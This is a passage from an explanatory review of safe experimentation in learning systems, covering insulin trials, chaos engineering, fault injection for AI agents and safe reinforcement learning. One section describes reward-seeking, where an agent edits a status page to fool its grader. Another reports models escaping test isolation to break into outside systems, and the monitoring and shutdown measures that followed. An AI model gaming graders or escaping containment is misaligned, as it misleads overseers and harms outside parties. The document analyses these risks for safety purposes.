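Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL) between the first and last 24 hours. Time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, and time with low glucose stayed at just over 1%. Doctors accepted 90.2% of the recommendations.

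However, the trial had no control group, so the system may have done no better than ordinary care. The patients were in hospital to improve their glucose control, and when the team calculated how many patients it needed, it assumed that doctors' own adjustments would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, exactly the fall that the trial found.

The trial also excluded most of the disturbances that simulations add. Patients ate standard meals at the usual times, had no scheduled exercise and kept their other diabetes drugs unchanged. Before deployment, the team had tested the system with noisy and missing data, but the trial could not show how the system would handle a skipped meal or a long walk.

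Wang and colleagues defined a severe low as a reading below 2.2 mmol/L (40 mg/dL) or an episode that required another person's help. None occurred in the 16 patients treated for five days each, but that is only 80 patient-days of evidence. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for crashes, this rules out with 95% confidence only rates above about one severe low every 27 patient-days.

Staff checked glucose seven times a day, with the last check at bedtime. Patients also wore continuous sensors, but the alarms were off and doctors did not use the readings to guide treatment. A mild low during the night could therefore have gone unnoticed until someone examined the sensor data.

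### Randomised trials

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven randomised trials published from 2020 to 2025. None found an increase in severe low blood sugar or other serious adverse events, but the trials were generally small and short, and tested very different systems.

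One trial compared a machine-learning system with senior specialists over five days in hospital. Patients in the machine-learning group spent 76.4% of the time with their glucose in the target range, compared with 73.6% in the specialists' group. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the system met the trial's standard for being no worse than the specialists. Rodrigues and colleagues do not describe the system as reinforcement learning.

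In another trial, six adults spent a week using their usual automated system and a week using AIDANET, which doses insulin without meal announcements. Without announcements, their glucose was in range 67.7% of the time and low 1.6% of the time, while staff monitored safety remotely. AIDANET's neural network imitates an existing controller using much less memory, so its training did not involve trying new doses.

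These trials provide encouraging evidence that AI-assisted dosing is safe, but they compared it with standard care or another dosing method, so they don't show whether deliberate disturbances during training help.

### Consent, equipoise and independent monitoring

A dosing system that tries an uncertain dose puts the patient at risk, whereas Google itself bore the consequences of any poor settings when it varied the fans in a data centre. Much of the benefit from trying uncertain doses may also go to people who use the system later. Kashani and colleagues' method is easier to justify in this respect, because a patient whose settings vary would also benefit from what the program learns.

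Patients can give informed consent only if they know that the system will choose some doses partly to learn from them. They also need to know how far those doses may depart from the best-known dose, what could go wrong and what staff would do about it. They must be free to leave without losing their usual care. Nobody can list a learning system's doses in advance, so patients have to consent to fixed limits on them instead. Parents give permission for children, and researchers normally seek the child's agreement too. Wang and colleagues had approval from the hospital's ethics committee and written consent from every patient in their trial.

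*Clinical equipoise* means experts are uncertain which of two treatments is better. It makes random assignment fair, because nobody knowingly gives a patient the worse treatment. The comparison between the machine-learning system and senior specialists plausibly met this condition.

Small changes to a controller's settings may be defensible at first, when nobody knows whether slightly more or slightly less insulin would be better for a particular patient. But as the program learns which direction is worse, continuing to try that direction becomes harder to defend. Kashani and colleagues kept the changes the same size throughout their simulations. In a human trial, researchers might have to shrink or stop them once the better direction was clear, even if the program then took longer to detect later shifts in the patient's needs.

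Giving someone insulin for a meal and then withholding the meal could never meet the condition, because it is known to be worse than ordinary care. Meal and exercise challenges need a different justification, since they aren't treatments. Researchers have to keep the risk low, show that the knowledge gained justifies the risk, and tell participants that they may not benefit.

A doctor who can reject a dose protects one patient at a time but may miss a pattern across patients. For example, an update to the dosing policy might make mild episodes of low blood sugar slightly more common without causing any emergency. A monitoring board with no stake in the trial's success can compare data from before and after each update and stop the trial if results get worse. To do this, the board needs a record of every policy change and every adverse event.

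## Software services and AI agents exposed to injected faults

Software engineers can disturb a live system more freely than doctors can disturb a patient, because a stopped server can usually be running again within minutes. Netflix's program Chaos Monkey routinely shuts down the company's servers while customers are watching, and engineers check whether the customers are affected. This practice is called *chaos engineering*. Researchers now inject similar faults into the work of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task by calling software tools. Some researchers also train the agents on the results.

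### How Netflix tests a live service

A chaos experiment starts with the *steady state*, a measurement that shows the service is working normally. *Chaos Engineering* (2017) describes how Netflix uses the number of videos customers start each second. Netflix's engineers avoid finer measurements, such as the load on one processor, because a processor can be overloaded while every customer's video plays properly.

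The engineers then state a hypothesis about the steady state. For Chaos Monkey, the hypothesis is that one server stopping abnormally does not affect the number of videos served, according to *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018). The engineers measure the service during a control phase and an experimental phase and compare the two. If the number of videos served leaves its normal range, the hypothesis is false.

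Engineers run the experiments on the live service because they want to build confidence in that service, and a test copy may differ from it. They also automate and repeat the experiments, since nobody can predict every failure. *Observability and Chaos Engineering on System Calls for Containerized Applications in Docker* (2019) lists both practices among five principles of the field. Many practitioners seem less keen on experimenting in production. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025) reviewed their writing on chaos engineering and found that it often mentioned the steady state and the hypothesis, but surprisingly seldom mentioned experiments in production.

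### Small groups and abort conditions

An experiment's *blast radius* is the harm it can do. Engineers can limit this harm by exposing only a small group of customers to the experiment or by isolating the part of the system under test. *Chaos Engineering of Ethereum Blockchain Clients* (2021) gives the example of running the target in a container, a sealed-off package of software. Engineers can also set an *abort condition*, a rule for ending the experiment early.

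The size of the group is a compromise. Suppose a video service injects a fault for 1% of its viewers and picks another 1% at random for comparison. Each group normally starts about 500 videos a minute, and the engineers will abort if the affected group falls 10% behind. Two groups of this size typically differ by about 32 videos a minute by chance, so a gap of 50 in one minute could easily be a false alarm.

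With groups a tenth of the size, each group starts about 50 videos a minute, and the two typically differ by about 10 by chance. A 10% fall is then only 5 videos, too few to notice in a minute. To be as sure as before, the engineers have to run the fault ten times as long, which stops as many videos as the test with larger groups did.

The smaller group is still safer because the fault may be worse than anyone expects. If it stops every video, the count drops from 50 to zero and the engineers know within a minute, after losing 50 videos instead of 500.

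### The people did the learning

When a chaos experiment fails, the developers receive a report and fix the code that should have handled the error. The software does not learn from the failure, so it would respond the same way each time Chaos Monkey shut down the same server until somebody changed the code.

Chaos engineering is a form of testing, although the wider organisation may well improve through it. Developers who know that any server may go down on a working day have a good reason to write software that keeps running when one does. NASA's F-15 project improved in a similar way when engineers used the results of simulated faults to redesign the controller.

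*ChaosEater* (2025) uses a language model to do some of the experimenter's work, planning chaos experiments on services that run on Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of containers. Its instructions are to define one steady state at a time, choose something measurable such as throughput or the error rate, and begin with the component most likely to have trouble. The model studies faults in these services, whereas training an agent to recover from faults requires exposing the agent itself to them.

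### Failed calls, wrong outputs and broken services

Suppose an agent has to book a hotel room for less than $200. It finds one for €200 and calls a currency tool. Researchers can make the call fail by having the tool return an error or nothing. Either result shows that something is wrong, and trying again may be enough.

Developers can also make a tool return a wrong output instead of an error. Suppose an agent is booking a €200 hotel room when a euro is worth $1.10. The room costs $220, but a tool that divides by the exchange rate instead of multiplying gives about $182. No error message appears, so the agent books a room that is over budget unless it checks the figure. An agent trained only on failed calls would not learn to check, because it would learn to treat the absence of an error as success.

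The right response also depends on which tool has failed. An agent can safely repeat a currency conversion, but if a payment call times out, the payment may still have gone through, and repeating the call could charge the customer twice. A useful set of training faults has to include cases where the obvious fix causes harm.

AIOpsLab, a test bed built by Microsoft and university researchers, injects faults into cloud services to test AI agents that repair them. It runs working copies of small applications, such as a hotel-booking site, sends them simulated customer traffic, and then breaks something, for instance by withdrawing a program's permission to use a database. The agent receives logs and performance measurements and can run commands. Depending on the task, it has to notice the fault, find it, explain its cause or repair it. Afterward, the researchers can delete the damaged copy and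 start a new one, so they can recover even if an attempted repair destroys the database.

### Training agents to recover

*PALADIN* (2025) describes a method for training agents on failed tool calls. A simulator inserts errors into the calls, and a dictionary pairs the errors with ways to recover from them. The simulator records the agent's reasoning, its recovery actions and the outcome. The researchers built more than 50,000 of these records and trained language models of several sizes on them. They report relative improvements of 57% to 66% in the recovery rate.

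The agents kept 95.2% of this performance with tools they had not used in training. For example, an agent that recovered from 80 of 100 failures with familiar tools would recover from about 76 with new ones. This small loss suggests that the agents learned something more general than how particular tools behave.

A new tool is a weaker test of an agent than a new kind of fault. A time-out from a weather service looks much like a time-out from a map service, and the same response works for both. An agent that handles time-outs from every unfamiliar tool might still accept a wrong exchange rate when a tool returns one.

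When a tool fails in use, *PALADIN* also searches a collection of past failures for a similar one and shows the agent how to recover from it. The 95.2% therefore reflects both training and look-up. Giving the same collection to agents with and without training on faults would show how much the training contributes.

The amount of recovery data may also matter. *PALADIN*'s collection is over a hundred times larger than the one that made Shin and colleagues' robot worse at recovering. A record of an earlier recovery is useful only if the agent can recognize that the same problem has returned. One of Li and colleagues' insulin-dosing agents failed to do this when a leak recurred.

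### Contradictory and outdated information

An agent can also struggle when its tools all work but the information it receives is poor. *When Stress Becomes Signal*, by researchers at the bank Santander, tests how groups of language-model agents handle such information. The researchers wrote 50 requests to assess the risks facing a bank, then made ten harder versions of each. They added contradictory claims, inserted extra ratios and caveats, made references ambiguous or mixed in outdated figures, varying the degree of each change at random.

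Five arrangements of agents answered the requests, and an automatic judge scored the answers for coherence, well-founded inference, handling of contradictions, and structure. The table's last column gives the Jensen gap, the paper's own statistic.

| Arrangement | Quality, clean requests | Quality, stressed requests | Relative drop | Jensen gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.831 | 0.566 | 31.8% | 0.079 |
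| Four specialists and a summariser | 0.814 | 0.547 | 32.8% | 0.087 |
| Optimist, pessimist and arbitrator | 0.834 | 0.553 | 33.7% | 0.078 |
| The same debate with a supervising controller | 0.821 | 0.553 | 32.6% | 0.081 |
| Three independent analysts and a consensus builder | 0.840 | 0.543 | 35.4% | 0.098 |

Stress lowered quality by about a third in every arrangement. The three independent analysts scored best on clean requests and worst on stressed ones, where the single agent did best. The differences are small, but they don't support the idea that adding agents protects against bad information.

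The researchers were looking for something else, which they call an antifragility-compatible regime. Their framework, CAFE (Cognitive Antifragility Framework for Evaluation), asks whether the agents' responses to stress vary in a way that a later learning method could use. It fits a curve that predicts the judge's scores from the amount of each kind of stress. It then works backward from the scores of each answer to the amount of stress that would best explain them, and compares the spread of these reconstructed amounts with the spread the researchers put in:

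Jensen gap = spread of reconstructed stress − spread of designed stress.

Spread here means the variance summed over the four kinds of stress. For example, if two requests have levels of 0.4 and 0.6 for one kind of stress, each is 0.1 from the average, so the variance is 0.01. If the agents' answers look like responses to stress levels of 0.3 and 0.7, the reconstructed variance is 0.04, and the gap between the two variances is 0.03. The paper classes any gap above 0.01 as antifragility-compatible, and all five arrangements exceeded that threshold.

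The arrangement with the largest positive gap also lost the most quality, so a positive gap doesn't mean that the agents improved. The researchers stress that they built no mechanism for learning from the results. For example, they suggest sending contradictory requests to agents that debate, or requests with outdated figures to an agent that checks dates, and then measuring whether quality rises.

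The gap may not be a reliable sign of something to learn. The fitted curves explain slightly less than half of the variation in the judge's scores. The method selects a stress level that fits the scores while staying close to the designed level, so unexplained scatter tends to push the reconstructed levels apart. This would produce a positive gap even if the scatter were pure chance. Running the same calculation on scores with random scatter added would show how much of the gap comes from scatter. The most important test is still to train agents on the supposedly useful stress, as the researchers propose, and see whether they improve.

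### What else varied training may teach

Training on many kinds of faults may fill gaps left by training on a few, but it could also encourage models to seek reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the total amount of computing held fixed, favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

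A *reward-seeking* model works out what will earn a high score and does that, whether or not the user wants it. Suppose an agent is learning to repair a web service, and its grader checks only whether the service's status page shows green. A reward-seeking agent may edit the status page because that is easier than finding the fault.

Variety matters because it spreads practice across more kinds of fault. If 10,000 training attempts are divided evenly, the agent gets 1,000 attempts at each of ten kinds of fault, but just ten at each of 1,000 kinds, which may be too few to learn how to repair a particular database. Every attempt has a grader, though, so the agent can practise working out what graders reward in all 10,000.

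*Physics of RL*, an earlier post on the same question, describes this as a race in a simple model. The expected reward in one environment is

p × s + (1 − p) × l,

where p is the chance that the model reasons about reward in a given attempt, s is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. Training pushes p upward in proportion to p(1 − p)(s − l). If p is 1%, s is 0.6 and l is 0.4, the push is about 0.002, which is very weak. In a single environment, the task-specific skill may improve until l reaches 0.6, and the push disappears before p has grown much.

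With many environments, each task-specific skill improves slowly, so the advantage of reasoning about reward lasts longer. If that reasoning carries over between environments, the weak reinforcement it gets in each one adds up. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes to become dominant, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting rate.

The model predicts this outcome only if reasoning about reward increases reward more than task-specific skill does at first, and transfers at least as well. The first condition fails if the grader can't be fooled, because an agent that can get a high score only by repairing the service gains little by thinking about the score.

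The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking by teaching models that their grader's preferences conflicted with those of another authority, such as the user. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Both experiments compare models with more and less reinforcement learning, so neither isolates the effect of variety.

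The objection is awkward for training on faults because the same variety makes the training work. An agent that practises on many faults can't memorise one repair, just as a robot that practises on many floors can't memorise one floor. The framework gives no reason to expect only bad habits to spread, and the agent may pick up good ones, such as checking a result before relying on it or making a backup before changing anything.

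Researchers who add more kinds of fault should also add training, so that the agent still gets enough practice on each. They should grade its repairs with measurements it can't alter, such as whether simulated customers can still book a room.

Testing on held-out faults is not enough to detect reward-seeking. A reward-seeking agent may do very well on a fault it has never met, because that fault is graded too. Researchers also need test cases in which scoring well and helping the user require different actions. If an agent edits the status page in those cases instead of repairing the service, it has learned to pursue the score, even if it appears to repair many unfamiliar faults.

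### When the test environment fails as a barrier

Injected faults are harmless only if their effects stay inside the test environment. A simulated burst pipe can't flood a real house, but an agent in a test environment runs on real computers that may be connected to others.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Fault-injection test beds depend on the same kind of isolation, although this evaluation did not test recovery from faults.

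SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI responded in August with stricter isolation, continuous monitoring, and a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it intended to release. The barrier failed again on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in the network controls and reached an outside chatbot. Stan's (2026) *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful message, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

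The company then paused all training and testing of its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The eventual goal is for developers to produce safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk used in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper acknowledges that making safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are in those fields will be difficult.

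In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, use by staff and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A central system can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed this system to stop the output if the system itself breaks down, according to the company's *Control Room*.

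The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to act. In September, the agent had access to the chatbot for about two hours and 40 minutes. If staff had ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the new system would have cut that time to about 16 minutes, nearly all of it spent detecting the problem and responding to the alert. Shortening it further would require faster detection or an automatic stop that works.

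OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment, which applies the idea of chaos engineering to the barrier. Engineers can also test the automatic stop without a capable model, by making a harmless outside connection from an otherwise empty test environment and seeing whether the job shuts down.

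## What keeps a deliberate disturbance recoverable

A disturbance is easiest to recover from when it is small, reaches few people or machines, ends soon and shows its effects quickly. A proven fallback controller and a physical way to undo the damage also help. The seven cases rely on these conditions to very different degrees. Software has two rows below because stopping a server and testing an agent carry different risks.

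| Case | Size of change | What it can harm | Duration | Time to notice trouble | Fallback | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server-floor cooling | Settings within their past range | One floor | 3 hours | 30 seconds between readings | Old controllers | Speed up the fans |
| Power grids | Usually one line | Nothing real | 4 simulated hours | Immediate | None needed | Restart the simulator |
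| Robots | Pushes, objects moved a few centimetres | One robot and nearby objects | Seconds | Seconds | A person takes over | Set up the scene again |
| Automated driving | Virtual cars cut in | One real car | One short drive | Immediate | Closed track, no real traffic | Restart the test |
| Aircraft | Tail surface held up to 4° from trim | The crew and aircraft nearby | One manoeuvre | Fraction of a second | Conventional controller | Switch off the fault |
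| Insulin (ward trial) | Doses a doctor accepts | 16 patients | Up to 5 days | Hours between checks | The doctor's own dosing | Sugar, while the insulin wears off |
| Live software | One server or a small share of users | Some customers | Minutes | About a minute | Abort the test | Restart the server |
| AI agents | Broken tools in a test copy | Outside systems, if isolation fails | One task | 12 minutes in one escape | Halt the run | Delete the copy |

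The limits depend on one another, because a smaller change gives people more time to react. In the earlier exercise example, staff had to act at 100 mg/dL to keep glucose from going below 70. If glucose fell half as fast, they could wait until 85.

A time limit helps only if the harm stops when the disturbance ends, which is roughly true of a slowed fan but not of an insulin dose.

### Limits that fail together

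Two safeguards protect much less than they seem to if one fault can defeat both. Suppose a cooling controller makes a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 100, and a temperature alarm misses one dangerous hour in 100. If the two fail independently, a mistake goes unnoticed about once in 10,000 hours. Now suppose half of the controller's mistakes come from a thermometer that reads too low, and the alarm uses the same thermometer. The alarm misses all of those, so a mistake goes unnoticed about once in 200 hours.

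A fixed range for the fan speed would still work in this example because it doesn't depend on the thermometer. Similarly, in insulin dosing, a glucose sensor that reads too high can cause the policy to give too much insulin and keep the low-glucose alarm from sounding, but a fingerstick test can reveal the error.

A safeguard can also rely on the same model as the decisions it checks. In Google's building trials, the same ten networks chose the settings and checked them against the limits, so a mistake common to all ten would have passed the check.

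A fallback may depend on the same equipment as the policy it replaces. If an insulin pump's tubing leaks, changing the dosing program won't help, because every program delivers insulin through that tubing. NASA's arrangement was better in this respect because the experimental network ran on a single computer and the conventional controller ran on four separate channels.

Limiting the number of users has a similar weakness. A fault that engineers inject for 1% of viewers can still affect everyone if it overloads a shared database.

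### A budget for average harm

The usual way to put safety into reinforcement learning is a *constrained decision problem*, known in full as a constrained Markov decision process:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here π is the policy and J_R is its expected total reward in one episode. J_C is its expected total *cost*, a separate score for harm, and d is the most harm the designers will accept. Because the scores are separate, a policy can't make up for excess harm by earning more reward.

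Many methods solve the problem by maximising

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The multiplier λ sets the weight of the penalty for harm. The program raises λ while average harm is above the limit and lowers it while average harm is below.

Because the constraint limits only the average cost per episode, it permits rare disasters. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a budget of 25 that has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in ten others. Its average cost is 10, which is within budget, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget.

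They measured this tail with *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), here the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. In the example, CVaR is 100. They then trained simulated robots with five standard safe-learning algorithms on three navigation tasks and ran each finished policy for 100 episodes. In every reported combination of algorithm and task, CVaR was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

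Most of these policies also exceeded the ordinary budget, so training with the constraint does not guarantee that the resulting policy obeys it. One algorithm stayed within the budget on the easiest task, with an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139. It also earned only 2.9 points of reward, compared with about 25 for the best policies.

Raising the penalty for harm didn't solve the problem on that task, because the robot's reward fell toward zero before the worst episodes came within the allowed level of harm. But on two tasks in which robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit, several methods controlled the worst episodes and kept the reward high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that success depends on whether a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. If the only route to the goal runs between hazards, designers may have to change the task.

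A limit on CVaR is stricter, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes its use in medicine to control rare but severe side effects. But CVaR is still an average, taken over the worst episodes, so a limit on it can allow a rare, severe episode. If one episode in 1,000 has a cost of 1,000 and the rest have a cost of zero, the overall average is 1 and the average of the worst tenth is 10, both within a budget of 25.

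*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold. It does not limit the size of the excess, so a cost just above the threshold counts the same as a catastrophic one.

According to Su and colleagues, most power-system constraints must hold at every moment, including many limits on equipment and voltage. They warn that methods that penalize harm can only encourage a policy to stay within such limits. Methods that correct or block each action can guarantee that the limits hold, if the model of the grid is accurate.

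All of these formulas also assume that the cost score captures the harm people care about. A score that counts only collisions, for example, misses the harm done by a robot that frightens people without touching them. The standard budget applies to the finished policy, so it doesn't cover the damage a deliberate disturbance can do during training.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

*Bayesian optimisation* is a way to tune a few settings with as few trials as possible. After each trial, it updates a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that gives every untried setting a predicted result and an uncertainty. The safe version tries a setting only if even a pessimistic estimate of the result is acceptable:

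μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h.

Here x is the setting, μ is the predicted result, σ is its uncertainty, β sets the degree of caution, and h is the lowest safe result.

Suppose engineers want to save power by slowing the fans on a server floor. They run the fans at one speed for an hour and record the margin, meaning how many degrees the aisle stays below its limit. The margin must not fall below zero, so h is 0. They know that 70% of full speed is safe, and they set β to 2. The predictions in this table are made up, with the uncertainty after each one:

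| Fan speed | Predicted margin at first | Pessimistic margin | Predicted margin after a trial at 65% | Pessimistic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.0 ± 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 ± 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 65% | 3.2 ± 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.0 ± 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 60% | 2.4 ± 1.4 | −0.4 | 2.1 ± 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 55% | 1.6 ± 2.0 | −2.4 | 1.2 ± 1.4 | −1.6 |

At first, the model predicts that 60% is safe with a margin of 2.4 degrees, but the prediction is too uncertain for the program to try that speed. The program tries 65% instead and measures a margin of 3 degrees. This reduces the uncertainty at nearby speeds, and 60% becomes acceptable. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, considers the acceptable settings that might be the best or might reveal more safe ones, and tries the most uncertain of them.

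The method needs at least one safe setting to start from. For data centres, Lu and colleagues suggest running the fans and water at very high settings, which is expensive but keeps the servers cool. Their own exploration method, which is not Bayesian, gradually enlarges a region of safe settings around this point.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reports the first use of SafeOpt to tune a controller, on a small drone. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) lists later uses on motor drives, a pendulum and legged robots.

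SafeOpt comes with a proof that, with high probability, it never tries an unsafe setting. But the proof holds only if β is large enough, and the required size depends on how sharply the result can change from one setting to the next, which engineers rarely know. According to Stenger and colleagues, most practical applications set β to a constant such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the guarantee. They cite one project that reported safety violations caused by a misconfigured model.

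*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested SafeOpt in 10,000 runs on one simulated problem. SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs with β fixed at 2, and in none with a valid β. When the researchers used the valid formula but assumed the result varied more smoothly than it did, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although they had set the allowed failure probability at 1%. Assuming too much variation is safer, but SafeOpt may then find no new setting it can try.

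Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type methods in practice if they depend on this smoothness bound. Their alternative keeps the statistical model for choosing promising settings but takes it out of the safety check. A setting is acceptable if

y − E − L × distance ≥ h,

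where y is a measured result at a known safe setting, E is the largest possible measurement error, and L is the fastest rate at which the result can change.

In the fan example, suppose the measured margin at 65% fan speed is 3 degrees, the measurement error is at most 0.5 degrees, and each point of fan speed changes the margin by at most 0.5 degrees. The program may lower the speed by five points, to 60%, because 3 − 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 0. If both bounds are right, the aisle is guaranteed to stay within its limit. If the margin can change by 0.7 degrees per point, the aisle could end up 1 degree above its limit.

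Other researchers have tried to relax the assumptions behind the statistical version. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the smoothness bound from data. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) allows for measurement errors that vary in size or are occasionally extreme, because the usual assumptions about errors fail in many applications. Equipment also changes over time, so a fan speed that was safe in March may be too low in July.

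In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) tested another version on a real pendulum that a rotating arm keeps upright. The program generated many random functions that fit the measurements so far and used the lowest as its pessimistic estimate. It tuned two controller settings in 20 trials, and neither the arm nor the pendulum exceeded its angle limit in any of them. The pendulum swung much less after the tuning.

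The guarantee behind this result is weaker than the clean record suggests. It assumes that the real pendulum's behaviour comes from the same distribution as the random functions. Under that assumption, each trial has at least a 90% chance of being safe. If each trial independently had a 10% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe trial in 20 would be 88%. Lu and colleagues note that the probability of an unsafe event on server floors also builds up over repeated runs.

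### Learned reset policies

A robot can also learn to return to its starting point and to stop an attempt when it may not be able to return. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, one to do a task and one to undo it. Before each action, the reset policy estimates how well it could recover afterward. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes over.

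If a successful return earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, the estimate is the probability of getting back. Suppose a robot is pushing a puck across a table and the threshold is 80%. The robot can make a push that leaves a 95% chance of recovering the puck. If the next push would send the puck close to the edge and reduce that chance to 60%, the robot brings the puck back instead. As the reset policy improves, the robot can safely explore more of the table.

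To guard against overconfidence, Eysenbach and colleagues normally used 20 networks to make the estimate and stopped the attempt if any of their estimates fell below the threshold. In a simulated version of the puck task, the robot eventually did as well as one with ordinary training and needed half as many manual resets. A simulated running robot on a cliff performed better than with ordinary training and needed about a tenth as many resets.

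The method doesn't guarantee safety, because the reset policy can't recognise a dangerous state until the robot has been stuck in that state or a similar one. Learning this way is acceptable when a mistake leaves a puck out of place on the floor, but not when it could harm a patient. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach. A real robot would also have to tell from its sensors whether it had returned to the start.

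Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, tested a related idea on a real remote-controlled race car. They began with a cautious policy from a simulator and combined it with a harm budget. The car follows its new policy only while

harm so far + pessimistic forecast of further harm < d.

The forecast assumes that the car takes the proposed action and then switches to the cautious policy. A penalty for uncertainty is added to the forecast. Suppose the budget is 25 and the car has used 12. If an action has a forecast of 8 and a penalty of 3, the total is 23 and the car may take it. If the forecast is 9 and the penalty is 6, the total is 27 and the cautious policy takes over.

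The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five repetitions, it ended up with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the harm budget throughout training. This is better evidence than a simulation because the car had to cope with delayed readings and delayed responses to its commands, although hitting a tyre with a model car does little damage.

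The proof behind the method assumes that the cautious policy is safe from the start and that the real car's behaviour is smooth, with known bounds, and lies within the model's range of uncertainty. In practice, Wendl and colleagues measured uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagreed. If none of the networks has data from a wet track, they may all be wrong in the same way, and the switch to the cautious policy will then come too late. The new policy learns from the same model, so a single model error can both cause the policy's mistake and keep it from being caught. The proof also limits only expected harm, so rare bad runs remain possible.

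### What a clean series of trials can show

The formula that Kalra and Paddock used for crash-free miles applies to any series of independent trials. If none of n trials fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this rate would cause in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 100 |
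| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 10 |

Thirty clean trials are weak evidence of safety. Even 3,000 may not be enough for a system that people use often. An insulin program that handles 3,000 meals without a failure may still fail once in 1,000 meals, or about once a year for someone who eats three meals a day.

The 20 clean trials on the pendulum give an upper bound of about 14% on the chance of failure per trial, so they can't confirm even the promised limit of 10%. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

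The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that staff would notice a failure, and that the system stays the same. Because of the first assumption, thirty days with one patient can't be treated as one day with each of 30 patients. A learning system violates the last assumption because it changes between trials. If engineers update the policy after 200 clean trials and then run 100 more clean trials, only the last 100 directly test the new version, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 3%.

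The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. A thousand trials of small changes in fan speed do not bound the failure rate when a chiller breaks. Running 3,000 trials in a simulator is easy, but the resulting bound applies only to failures in the simulator.

A trial large enough to demonstrate safety may itself cause harm. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, a trial of 3,000 uses will produce three failures on average and has only a 5% chance of producing none. The people running the trial therefore need to have a way to recover from failures in place before it begins.

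### Harms that cannot be scaled down or reversed

Some harms have no milder version that is safe to test in their place. Cutting one power line and restoring it shows how the grid reroutes power, but not what happens when protective equipment disconnects one line after another. Letting a patient's glucose fall to 65 mg/dL shows how fast it falls, but not whether the patient would have a seizure at 35. We learn little from a near miss in traffic about the injuries a collision would have caused.

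Other harms are small each time but add up. Repeated adjustments wear out valves, and repeated mild episodes of low blood sugar can dull the symptoms that warn a person with diabetes of the next one. Each disturbance may look recoverable when examined separately, so to detect the harm, researchers have to compare the current condition of the equipment or patient with the condition before the first disturbance.

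Restoring a machine doesn't always undo what it did. Engineers can delete a damaged test environment in seconds, but they can't unsend an email or make an outsider forget private data. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, it also harms people who never agreed to take part in the test.

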